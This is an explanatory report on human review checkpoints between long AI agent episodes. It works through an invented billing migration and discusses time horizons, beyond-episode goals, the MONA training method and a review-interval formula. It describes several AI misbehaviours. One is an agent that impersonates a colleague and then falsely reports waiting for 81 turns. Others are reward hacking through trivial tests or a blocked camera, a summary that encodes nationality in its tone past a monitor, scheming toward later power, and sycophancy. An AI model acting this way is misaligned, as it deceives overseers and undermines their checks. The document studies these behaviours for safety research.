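# Human review between AI agent episodes: what it bounds, what it costs and what it misses

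## What a review checkpoint between agent episodes is

A review checkpoint is a point in a long AI task where a person must approve, correct or reject the work so far before the system continues. Organisations use checkpoints when they give an AI agent a job that takes many hours and want to know before the end whether it is going well. Similarly, a building inspector checks the wiring before the plasterers cover it.

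An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a code repository. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary software that assembles what the model reads, carries out its tool calls and keeps track of the task. The paper retells one run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run never stopped for a check, and it ended after 22 minutes with nothing done and the account still under the wrong name.

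An episode is one bounded stretch of agent work that ends in output for someone or something else to use. The handoff is the point where that output becomes the input of the next episode. One agent can pass its files straight to another, but the handoff becomes a checkpoint when the next episode cannot begin without a person's decision. Programmers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a system's state that they can return to after a crash, but such a copy is a poor substitute for human review. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

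This report uses an invented example throughout. A company wants an agent to move its billing system to a new database, which will take the agent 40 hours. The company splits the job into eight five-hour episodes, and one engineer reviews the output of each episode before the next begins.

| Episode | Hours | What the agent hands over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–5 | An inventory of the old database and of every program that uses it |
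| 2 | 5–10 | A design for the new database, with a place for each old field |
| 3 | 10–15 | Scripts that copy the records, tried on a small sample |
| 4 | 15–20 | Billing programs rewritten to use the new database |
| 5 | 20–25 | A full copy of the records in a test environment |
| 6 | 25–30 | Last month's invoices from both systems, compared |
| 7 | 30–35 | The live service, switched to the new database |
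| 8 | 35–40 | The old database shut down, and documentation |

Suppose the agent decides in the second episode to store amounts of money to two decimal places, where the old system kept four. The design looks tidy, but some customers pay for usage at fractions of a cent, so their invoices will be slightly wrong. The engineer could notice this at the second handoff, when fixing it takes a few minutes. She could also notice it only at the sixth, when the scripts, the rewritten programs and the full copy all depend on it, or miss it altogether.

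### Three arrangements with one name

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for any arrangement of this sort, and it covers at least three that work differently.

Per-action approval takes place during an episode. When the agent is about to run a command or edit a file, the harness halts it and prompts the engineer to allow or refuse that one action. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version at one organisation, where an agent for keeping online services running recommends actions and engineers carry them out. Of the three arrangements, only this one can stop a destructive command just before it runs, but it is weak against faults spread over many actions. Every command that builds the two-decimal database is reasonable on its own, so an engineer who judges them one at a time may never consider how many decimals the company needs,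 and after several hours she may no longer be reading the prompts.

Plan approval comes before any work. The agent writes down how it intends to carry out the migration, and the engineer agrees or asks for changes. A mistaken intention is easy to correct at this stage because nobody has built anything on it. But the engineer can approve only what the plan contains. "Copy all billing amounts to the new database" is a sound line in a plan, yet work that follows it can still contain the rounding fault. Her approval also doesn't bind the agent to follow the plan, or help with facts that emerge only once the work has begun.

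At a handoff, the engineer reviews finished work. She has the design, the field definitions and any tests the agent ran, so she can check whether the whole design is right. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that can read a company's live systems but cannot change them, and that writes bug reports for engineers to review. The restriction matters because a handoff review comes after the agent has acted. If an agent deletes live records in hour three, rejecting its work in hour five will not bring them back. A company that relies on handoff reviews therefore still needs permissions, test environments or per-action prompts for whatever it cannot undo. In this report, "checkpoint" means only a review at a handoff, and evidence about the other two arrangements does not automatically apply to it.

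### Two jobs

People who recommend checkpoints expect them to keep the agent's horizon short and to give a person regular chances to catch errors. An agent's horizon is how far into the future it is trained or motivated to bring about consequences.

Catching errors and limiting how far ahead the agent's aims extend are separate functions, and either can succeed while the other fails. If the engineer is overworked and approves all eight handoffs unread, the rounding fault goes through. But if training only ever rewarded the agent for the results of a few hours' work, and the harness starts a fresh copy for each episode, her negligence does not by itself give the agent longer-range aims. A conscientious engineer might instead find the fault at the second handoff while working with a model trained on projects lasting for weeks. Her review does nothing to undo any longer-range aims that training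 may have given the model. The number of faults reviewers find is therefore not a measure of how far ahead a model's aims extend.

The first job depends on how far ahead training pushes a model to optimise, which the company's schedule does not settle. Training adjusts a model in response to what its actions led to, and some consequences come too late to affect any adjustment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the stretch of time after a model acts over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care what happens after that. If a developer trains a model from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, though it can be far shorter. It also need not match the unit the developer calls an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation. Some training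 methods reward a model for giving something up in one such unit to gain more in a later one. Finding out whether a particular method does so requires a close look at its details and preferably an experiment.

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode. A model can acquire one even though training never rewarded it for those later results. Such a model could have reason to behave well while people are training or checking it, to keep the chance of pursuing the goal later. Its good conduct in one episode, or even eight, would then be poor evidence of what it will do once the checks stop.

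### How much work an agent can do alone

Checkpoints matter because agents can do more than a few minutes of work. The best-known measure of how much they can do is the 50% time horizon from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 of August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported a figure of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

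By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, the suite held few very long tasks, and the human times for those were more often guesses than measurements. METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

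METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the result for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and first-hand ones are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found the doubling time stable to within 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are off by as much as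 individual people differ. For a 40-hour week, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours.

METR's own caveats are reasons to keep the eight checkpoints, even though a horizon of one working week matches the length of the whole billing migration. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long an agent can safely run alone. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so five agent-hours may hold much more than five human hours of work. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, and success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and varied on the rest. Most of METR's earlier tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can mark, and the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. When METR had people judge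 agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. The November update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports.

Figures from inside a company are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. The rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's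 numbers are its own estimates and its staff may have handed over different tasks as the models improved. Still, the company data seem the better guide for a billing migration, which has undocumented rules and old exceptions.

If each part of an eight-part job succeeded independently 35% of the time and nobody repaired anything in between, all eight would succeed about once in 4,400 attempts. At 79%, the best rate just quoted, they would all succeed about 15% of the time. Real episodes are not independent and many faults are small, but a long chain plainly needs correction along the way. The agent's own report that it has finished can't be relied on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to fix.

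Some evidence suggests that a person who looked in partway would find a problem. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and took a median of another 67% of the run to show. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are at best indicative, because an AI model did the annotation and the runs were short compared with a 40-hour migration, often a few dozen steps or fewer.

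### How long deployed agents run before a person steps in

Most organisations, when last surveyed, had people intervene in their agents' work much sooner than the horizons might suggest. Between 28 July and 29 October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems for which they had an answer, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. (The paper gives the first figure as "at most 10" in some places and "fewer than 10" in others.) Interviews with 20 teams suggested that the limits were deliberate. Sixteen had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and teams gave up some capability to keep control.

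The survey is over a year old, its respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the results as fixed rates. The 68% also does not measure how common checkpoints are, because a step is not a unit of time and an "intervention" may be just a user's next message. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a more recent account, covers one company's use of its own system for software requests. The median request took five cycles of work, human and machine together, and two human interventions.

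OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The daily total is about 46 agent-hours per researcher, more than the entire billing migration took. Split into five-hour episodes, that work would give each researcher about nine handoffs to review a day.

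## How a checkpoint shortens an agent's horizon, and when it does not

Nine reviews a day may catch many errors, but they shorten an agent's horizon only if verdicts like these also determine what training rewards. For example, the agent might first propose a design for the new billing database. The engineer scores the design by whether she expects the copying scripts to be easy to write and the invoices to come out right. Her score becomes the agent's reward, the number that training pushes the agent to increase, and nobody changes it later. If the invoices turn out wrong in episode 6, people will know, but the agent receives no penalty for the design.

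The agent therefore gets no extra reward for a scheme that starts in episode 2 and succeeds in episode 6. It can still learn to do work that serves the whole migration, because the engineer gives high scores to designs she expects to serve it. That foresight comes from the engineer, so it is limited by her ability to recognise a good design.

### A billion dollars by the end of next year

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a roughly 25% chance that a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods on varied long-horizon tasks would perform well in training largely as a way to gain power later. He thought training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. But much of the work people want from AI takes a long time, and it isn't obvious that a model with short-range aims could do it.

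Carlsmith answers with a toy example. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, but don't know how. You have an AI that could work out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward you give it for the plan or next step in front of you, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If you can recognise good next steps, the AI's best way to get its reward is to propose steps that lead to the billion. An AI with no long-term goal has then helped you reach one you could not have reached alone. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such a system as a succession of separate agents, each optimising over a very short time.

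The example depends on work being easier to check than to produce, which is often true for parts of the billing migration. The engineer can compare the new field definitions with the old ones much faster than she could write them, and the missing decimals are visible in that comparison. But judging whether the design will cope with twenty years of undocumented exceptions may take her almost as long as designing the database herself.

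Carlsmith concedes four grounds for pessimism about using short-horizon AIs for long-range work. Some of the most important tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to build one that optimises only for the short term. Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term one. And the method may be less competitive than training long-horizon agents directly. He still thinks that short-horizon systems can sometimes do this work at a superhuman level, and much more safely than an AI with a long-range goal. He adds that a failure of checking need not be catastrophic, because an AI that can persuade people to reward unworkable plans will produce attractive plans that fail, rather than plans to take over.

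### The same idea as a training method

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turns the idea into a form of reinforcement learning called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps work only in combination.

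Treat each episode of the billing migration as one step, and write r₂ for the reward in episode 2, r₃ for the reward in episode 3 and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent in episode 2 towards whatever gives the highest expected value of

r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + γ³r₅ + γ⁴r₆ + γ⁵r₇ + γ⁶r₈

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after the first and adds an approval score, A₂:

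r₂ + A₂

A₂ is an overseer's estimate of how much the agent's action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose the agent also writes, in episode 2, the test that the invoices must pass in episode 6. A strict test compares amounts to four decimals, and a loose one ignores differences below a cent. The engineer scores the strict test at 0.9 and the loose one at 0.8, because she expects the loose one to be slightly less useful. The work in episode 6 then earns 0.6 under the strict test and 1.0 under the loose one. With γ set to 1 and the other rewards equal, ordinary training adds the rewards from both episodes, which gives 1.5 for the strict test and 1.8 for the loose one, so it favours the loose test. MONA uses only the episode 2 scores, so it favours the strict one. This works even if the engineer doesn't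 suspect a trick, but if she had preferred the loose test, perhaps because it was easier to read, MONA would have favoured it too.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the task, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the approval. They also prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval score perfectly predicts what the best possible continuation would achieve. If the score instead predicts how well an expert would do from that point, they prove that the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the expert's.

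The researchers tested MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for it as for ordinary training. In one, a language model wrote tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, often all with the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

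The second setting was a loan office. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model soon scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor almost never caught it. Its summaries conveyed nationality through their tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances warmly and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no difference to its results.

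The third was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but a MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval scores noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so poor reviewing creates pressure to lengthen the horizon again.

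These are small environments, built to bring out the behaviour, and the two with language models had only two steps. The method is also difficult to apply to five-hour episodes. In MONA a step ends whenever the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment, so one episode of shell commands contains many steps. If a developer trains the agent on the result of the whole episode, training still rewards tricks that fit inside it. For example, the agent could write an easy test in the first hour and pass it in the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step no larger than the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately.

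The MONA paper does not claim that the method guarantees protection against long tricks. A short-sighted agent may stumble on the first half of a long trick because that half happens to score well by itself. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model may still pursue such tricks because of a character its developers gave it by other means.

The approval scores in the camera experiment came from a policy that the researchers already knew to be good, which few real reviewers have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced those scores with the output of simple classifiers trained on examples. In the data released with the original experiment, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never hacked the reward either,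 but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. The absence of hacking is weak evidence about safety here, since an agent that can barely do the task has few chances to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and he ran most configurations only once. Still, the result suggests that a usable approval signal may be harder to build than the original experiments imply.

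### When later results count towards the score

If the company held back the reward for the design until it had seen the invoices in episode 6, the agent would again have a long horizon, because it would have a reason to shape everything that happens between the design and the invoices. A company might want to wait because results are better evidence than forecasts and could improve the engineer's scores.

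Using a different agent for the later episodes doesn't solve this. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model, one that no longer learns, make the decision, and rewarded the summary according to how that decision turned out. The agent that wrote the summaries again learned to convey nationality through their tone, and the frozen model responded to it. The researchers rank ways of producing the approval score roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to the billing design, their ranking looks like this:

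| What the score for the design depends on | What can earn the agent a high score |
|---|---|
| Whether the engineer could finish the migration from it herself | Only designs she could carry through |
| Her own forecast of how useful it will be | Designs whose merits she can see |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also tricks that the predictor foresees but does not report |
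| A trial in which she completes the migration | Also tricks that she completes without noticing |
| A simulation in which the agent completes the migration | Most tricks that work in the simulation |
| The real outcome | The same tricks as in ordinary training |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. It gives the agent more freedom than the first, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. The engineer may still learn from late results when she writes her next instructions, as long as nobody uses them as rewards for the earlier episode.

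Even a strict ban on outcomes leaves a problem that the incentive theorem does not address. Carlsmith describes nearly the same procedure as a way to give a model long-term goals on purpose. A developer who wants an AI to maximise profit over several years can't wait years for each reward, but can reward short-term behaviour that looks likely to lead to profit, in the hope that the model comes to care about the profit itself. It is an open question whether the model would do so or would only learn to please the assessor. If it did come to care about profit, it would have a beyond-episode goal even though every episode was short. The assessor's forecasts might also be too imprecise to show which goal the model had learned, because behaviour that leads to a successful company in three years can look the same today as behaviour that leads to the same success but also does considerable harm to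 other people.

Farquhar and colleagues measured behaviour in small environments, and their experiments can't settle what a more capable model would come to care about after years of rewards for farsighted work.

### A checkpoint added after training

Most companies that set up checkpoints did not train the model they use. Its training horizon, the span over which training rewarded it for results, was fixed before they bought access. They control only the deployment horizon, how long the deployed agent works towards a goal before someone has to approve further work. Either horizon can be longer than the other.

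Suppose the developer trained the model on month-long projects, and the billing company runs it in five-hour episodes. The shorter episodes don't change any goals the model learned in training. Carlsmith thinks month-long training would make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely, because the model would have more practice in reasoning about distant consequences, though he admits this is partly a hazy intuition. A model whose only goal was reward within the month would already be a concern, because it could have reason to help with an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would bring it reward before the month ended. Such a model might plan around a rejection at the second handoff as it would any other obstacle.

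The reverse case is a model trained on short tasks and then placed in a harness that keeps giving it the next part of a long one. Carlsmith expects something like this to become common, since training on year-long tasks takes too long. The long-range aim is then mostly in the harness and its instructions, so a checkpoint that halts the harness does limit how far the whole system can pursue that aim. This protection lasts only until someone removes the checkpoint, which may require changing just one setting.

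If a company records which handoffs the engineer approved and the developer trains the next model on those records, her decisions become training rewards. These rewards may help keep the next model's horizon short, but they also push it to learn what gets her approval.

### Learning to win approval

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, takes only one step, so MONA offers no defence against it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A MONA agent has an incentive to control its approval score, and therefore to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

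The experiment most often discussed in this connection is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a second model imitating them, rate highly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then paid people to judge the output, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After the training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, though it was hardly more often correct. In one story setting, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that judges tend to try.

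In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples given to the story model lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model, which supplied the scores, received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

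Their check also has limits. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. When they put the cuts back but kept their other changes, the model learned little but still didn't hack the reward, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. Even so, relying on the effect sizes Wen and colleagues reported would be unwise. The flaw is also informative, because an engineer who gets a persuasive summary without the work behind it is in much the same position as that reward model.

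Chandna and colleagues do accept the general danger. They note that production systems have learned to mislead people, and attribute this to training on users' reactions rather than paid annotators' verdicts. A well-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet got the reply "That's incredibly powerful." An engineer who approves handoffs in between her other duties seems closer to a user than to an annotator, which is a reason for care before training on her approvals.

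Later work examines how the habit arises. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's recorded preferences skew the reward, and the skewed reward shifts the model's behaviour. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn to treat a challenge from a person as a sign that their answer was wrong. This is an interpretation, because the researchers couldn't examine the models' internals, but it matters for anyone who reviews by asking questions. If the engineer asks whether two decimals are enough and the agent changes the design to four, the change looks like a correction. But the same agent might have changed four to two if she had sounded doubtful about four.

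An agent that tries to win the reviewer's approval at each handoff can still have a short horizon, but the faults that remain in its work are the ones the reviewer is least likely to notice.

### Whether long-horizon training will win anyway

Carlsmith's fourth ground for pessimism, which may be the most practical, is that people want long-term results, such as the highest possible profit a year from now, and so have a strong incentive to train AI systems to pursue them directly. Carlsmith notes that safety training already encourages concern for long-term outcomes, since a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. Few people would be happy with an agent that had no concern for what happened after the handoff and left the reviewer to spot every later harm.

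A MONA agent also earns less measured reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game at first looked to experts like a blunder. A human overseer would probably have given that move a low score, and a program trained on such scores would have been unlikely to learn it. In 2025 the researchers advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA, because the risks were still limited and monitoring could catch most problems. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. A company that followed this advice would switch to MONA only at that point, and would have to give up performance just when its models were becoming most valuable.

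But most work lacks the exact reward that Go has. In the programming experiment, ordinary training scored higher on measured reward but produced worse programs. The commercial advantage of long-horizon training therefore depends on how well developers can measure results. It is probably large where a program can check the outcome, as with matching invoices, and smaller where the outcome is a database that other engineers can maintain for ten years. Training on long tasks is also slow, and plenty of useful work fits into short episodes. Carlsmith lists drafting research papers, running brief experiments and finding bugs in code.

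Neither Carlsmith nor Farquhar and colleagues measured how much a commercial developer would lose by keeping the training horizon short, and Heath's pilot is too small to show this. Carlsmith guesses that people may well train long-horizon systems even where they don't need them. A company that rents its model has little influence over that choice, but it can decide how many hours the agent works between reviews.

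## How long an episode should be: review time against wasted work

The billing company's five-hour episodes are a compromise. Shorter episodes would interrupt the engineer's other work more often, while longer ones would let the agent build more on a mistake before she could see it. This report's own formula, given below with illustrative inputs, shows roughly what episode length balances the interruptions against the wasted work.

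### A formula for the engineer's time

For each hour of agent work, the engineer spends on average this many hours of her own:

a/L + b + h·w·L·(1/d − 1/2)

| Symbol | Meaning | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Episode length, in hours of agent work | To be chosen |
| a | Fixed time per review, however much there is to read | 0.25 hours |
| b | Reading time per hour of agent work | 0.05 hours |
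| h | Faults per hour of agent work | 0.05, or one every 20 hours |
| w | Engineer's time lost per hour of agent work built on a fault | 0.4 hours |
| d | Detection rate, the chance that a review catches a fault that is there | 1, then 0.5 |

The first term covers getting ready to review. The engineer stops her other work, recalls where the migration stands and opens the right files. She does this once every L hours, so it adds a/L per hour of agent work. The second term covers the reading.

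The third term is the work wasted because of faults. If a fault is equally likely to enter at any moment in an episode of L hours, the agent builds on it for L/2 hours on average before the handoff. An engineer who catches the fault at the handoff loses only that work. Each time she misses it, the agent builds on the faulty output for another full episode before she can check again, which wastes L more hours.

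With a detection rate of d, it takes 1/d reviews on average to catch a fault, and all but the last of them are misses. The work built on an average fault is then

L/2 + L·(1/d − 1) = L·(1/d − 1/2)

Multiplying this by h and w gives the third term. With five-hour episodes, the agent does on average 2.5 hours of work on top of a fault before a perfect reviewer catches it, or 7.5 hours if the reviewer catches only half the faults.

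As L grows, the first term shrinks and the third grows. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best length:

L* = √( a / (h·w·(1/d − 1/2)) )

### The billing migration in numbers

With the values in the table and perfect detection, L* is √(0.25/0.01), or 5 hours. For the whole 40-hour migration, the engineer's hours come to:

| Episode length | Fixed time | Reading | Repairs if d = 1 | Total if d = 1 | Total if d = 0.5 |
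|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| 2.5 hours | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 20 hours | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10.5 | 26.5 |

If the engineer catches only half the faults, the best length falls to about 2.9 hours, and the migration takes 8.9 hours of her time. Her time changes slowly near the best length. With perfect detection, making episodes half or twice their best length adds one hour of her time over the whole migration. The figures for 20-hour episodes are the roughest, because an episode that long contains one fault on average and often more, and the formula counts each fault separately.

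The formula also treats a fault that passes the eighth and last review as if another episode and review would follow, but that fault goes into the live billing system. With d = 0.5 and five-hour episodes, an average of about 0.25 of the agent's two faults would survive the last review. Halving the length of the episodes would halve that number. A company that cares more about wrong invoices than about its engineer's time should therefore use shorter episodes than L*.

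### What changes the best length

Reading time, b, does not appear in L*. The engineer reads each hour of agent work once, whether she does it in eight sittings or forty, so slow reading adds time to the migration without changing how often she should review. That depends on the fixed time she needs to regain context at each review. If good preparation cut that time from 15 minutes to 5, the best episode length would fall from 5 hours to 2.9 and the total from 6 hours to 4.3. These results assume she doesn't have to reread earlier work. If she reread everything at every handoff, reading would take 9 hours at five-hour episodes instead of 2.

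The best episode length grows with the square root of the average time between faults, so an agent that makes a quarter as many faults should work only twice as long between reviews.

If an engineer misses many faults, she should review more often, since each missed fault lasts until the next review. But this doesn't help if frequent reviewing makes her too much less attentive. Suppose she catches half the faults with five-hour episodes, and the company switches to 2.5-hour episodes. The total falls from 10 hours to 9, but if the extra reviews lower her detection rate to 40%, it rises back to 10. Such a drop is plausible because *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more and commented less as they gained experience.

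### The same problem in computing

Computer operators faced this trade-off half a century ago, when they had to decide how often to spend time saving a long computation in case it crashed. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, observed that people chose the interval by rules of thumb with little to justify them. He derived a better one:

interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

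His example was an IBM 360/50 installation that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 15 hours of running time. The formula gave an interval of 21 minutes between saves. Engineers have used the formula for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

When d and w are both 1, the formula for L* becomes Young's, where a is the time to save and 1/h is the time between failures.

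*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) also accounts for the time a computer needs to restart after a failure. In Daly's simple model, slower restarts seemed to call for longer intervals. In a fuller model that allowed for failures during the restart itself, the best interval did not depend on restart time. Daly also simulated a 500-hour job with five-minute saves and ten-minute restarts. The fuller model's best interval was 117 minutes with a failure every 24 hours, and about 9 minutes with a failure every 15 minutes. In the second case, the simple model's estimate of the total running time was useless. But Daly showed that a slightly adjusted form of Young's rule never adds more than 5% to the total time, so a crude rule can choose a good interval even where it would predict the running time poorly.

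The analogy with human review fails in at least two ways. Young assumed that operators notice a failure almost as soon as it happens. An agent that rounds the billing amounts gives no sign that anything is wrong, so the formula for review needs a detection rate, which Young's does not. Operators can also restart a crashed job from a copy they can trust, whereas the last version the engineer approved may already contain the fault.

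She then has to work out how far back to go, which is difficult. Wang and colleagues could compare their results with earlier human labels for 88 failed runs, and in 37 of them they traced the error to a step before the one people had marked as decisive. In those runs, an engineer who went back only to the marked step would leave the original error in place.

The "half an episode" in the formula is also a low estimate, because it assumes that the engineer keeps all the sound work done before the fault. If she rejects the whole episode instead, the best length falls from 5 hours to 3.5. If she keeps the sound work but faults enter 18% of the way through each episode, which was the median for whole runs in the study by Wang and colleagues, the best length is 3.9 hours.

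A reviewer may also give the eighth handoff less attention than the first, whereas a disk saves every copy equally well. The formula here counts only the engineer's time, not machine time as Young did, so it leaves out the hours an agent waits for her. It also assumes equal spacing, which Daly takes to be best when failures arrive at a constant rate. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, start from different assumptions and favour gaps that never shrink as the work goes on.

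### A model built from watching people

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes closer to human review. Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When the final result looked wrong, the participants usually read the record from the start until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

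The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling method. It needs estimates of how likely the agent is to get each step right, and of how long people take to check a result and search for an error. The method works backwards from the end of the task. For each step that a person might have approved last, it computes the expected time for each possible next check and keeps the shortest. The time needed to explain a correction does not affect the schedule, because people have to correct every error no matter when they find it. Reading time drops out of L* for much the same reason.

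Zhou and colleagues also count the search for the error, which the billing formula includes only if w is large enough to cover it. The search takes longer in a longer episode, so counting it separately would make the best episode length shorter.

They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks at the computed points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is decent evidence for checking partway through, but weaker evidence for the computed schedule, because they didn't compare it with other ways of spacing the checks.

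The method also assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly, but in five of the 40 trials in the researchers' first study, participants failed to identify an error. Three of those trials were in the cooking game, where participants noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to correct it later.

### What is known about the inputs

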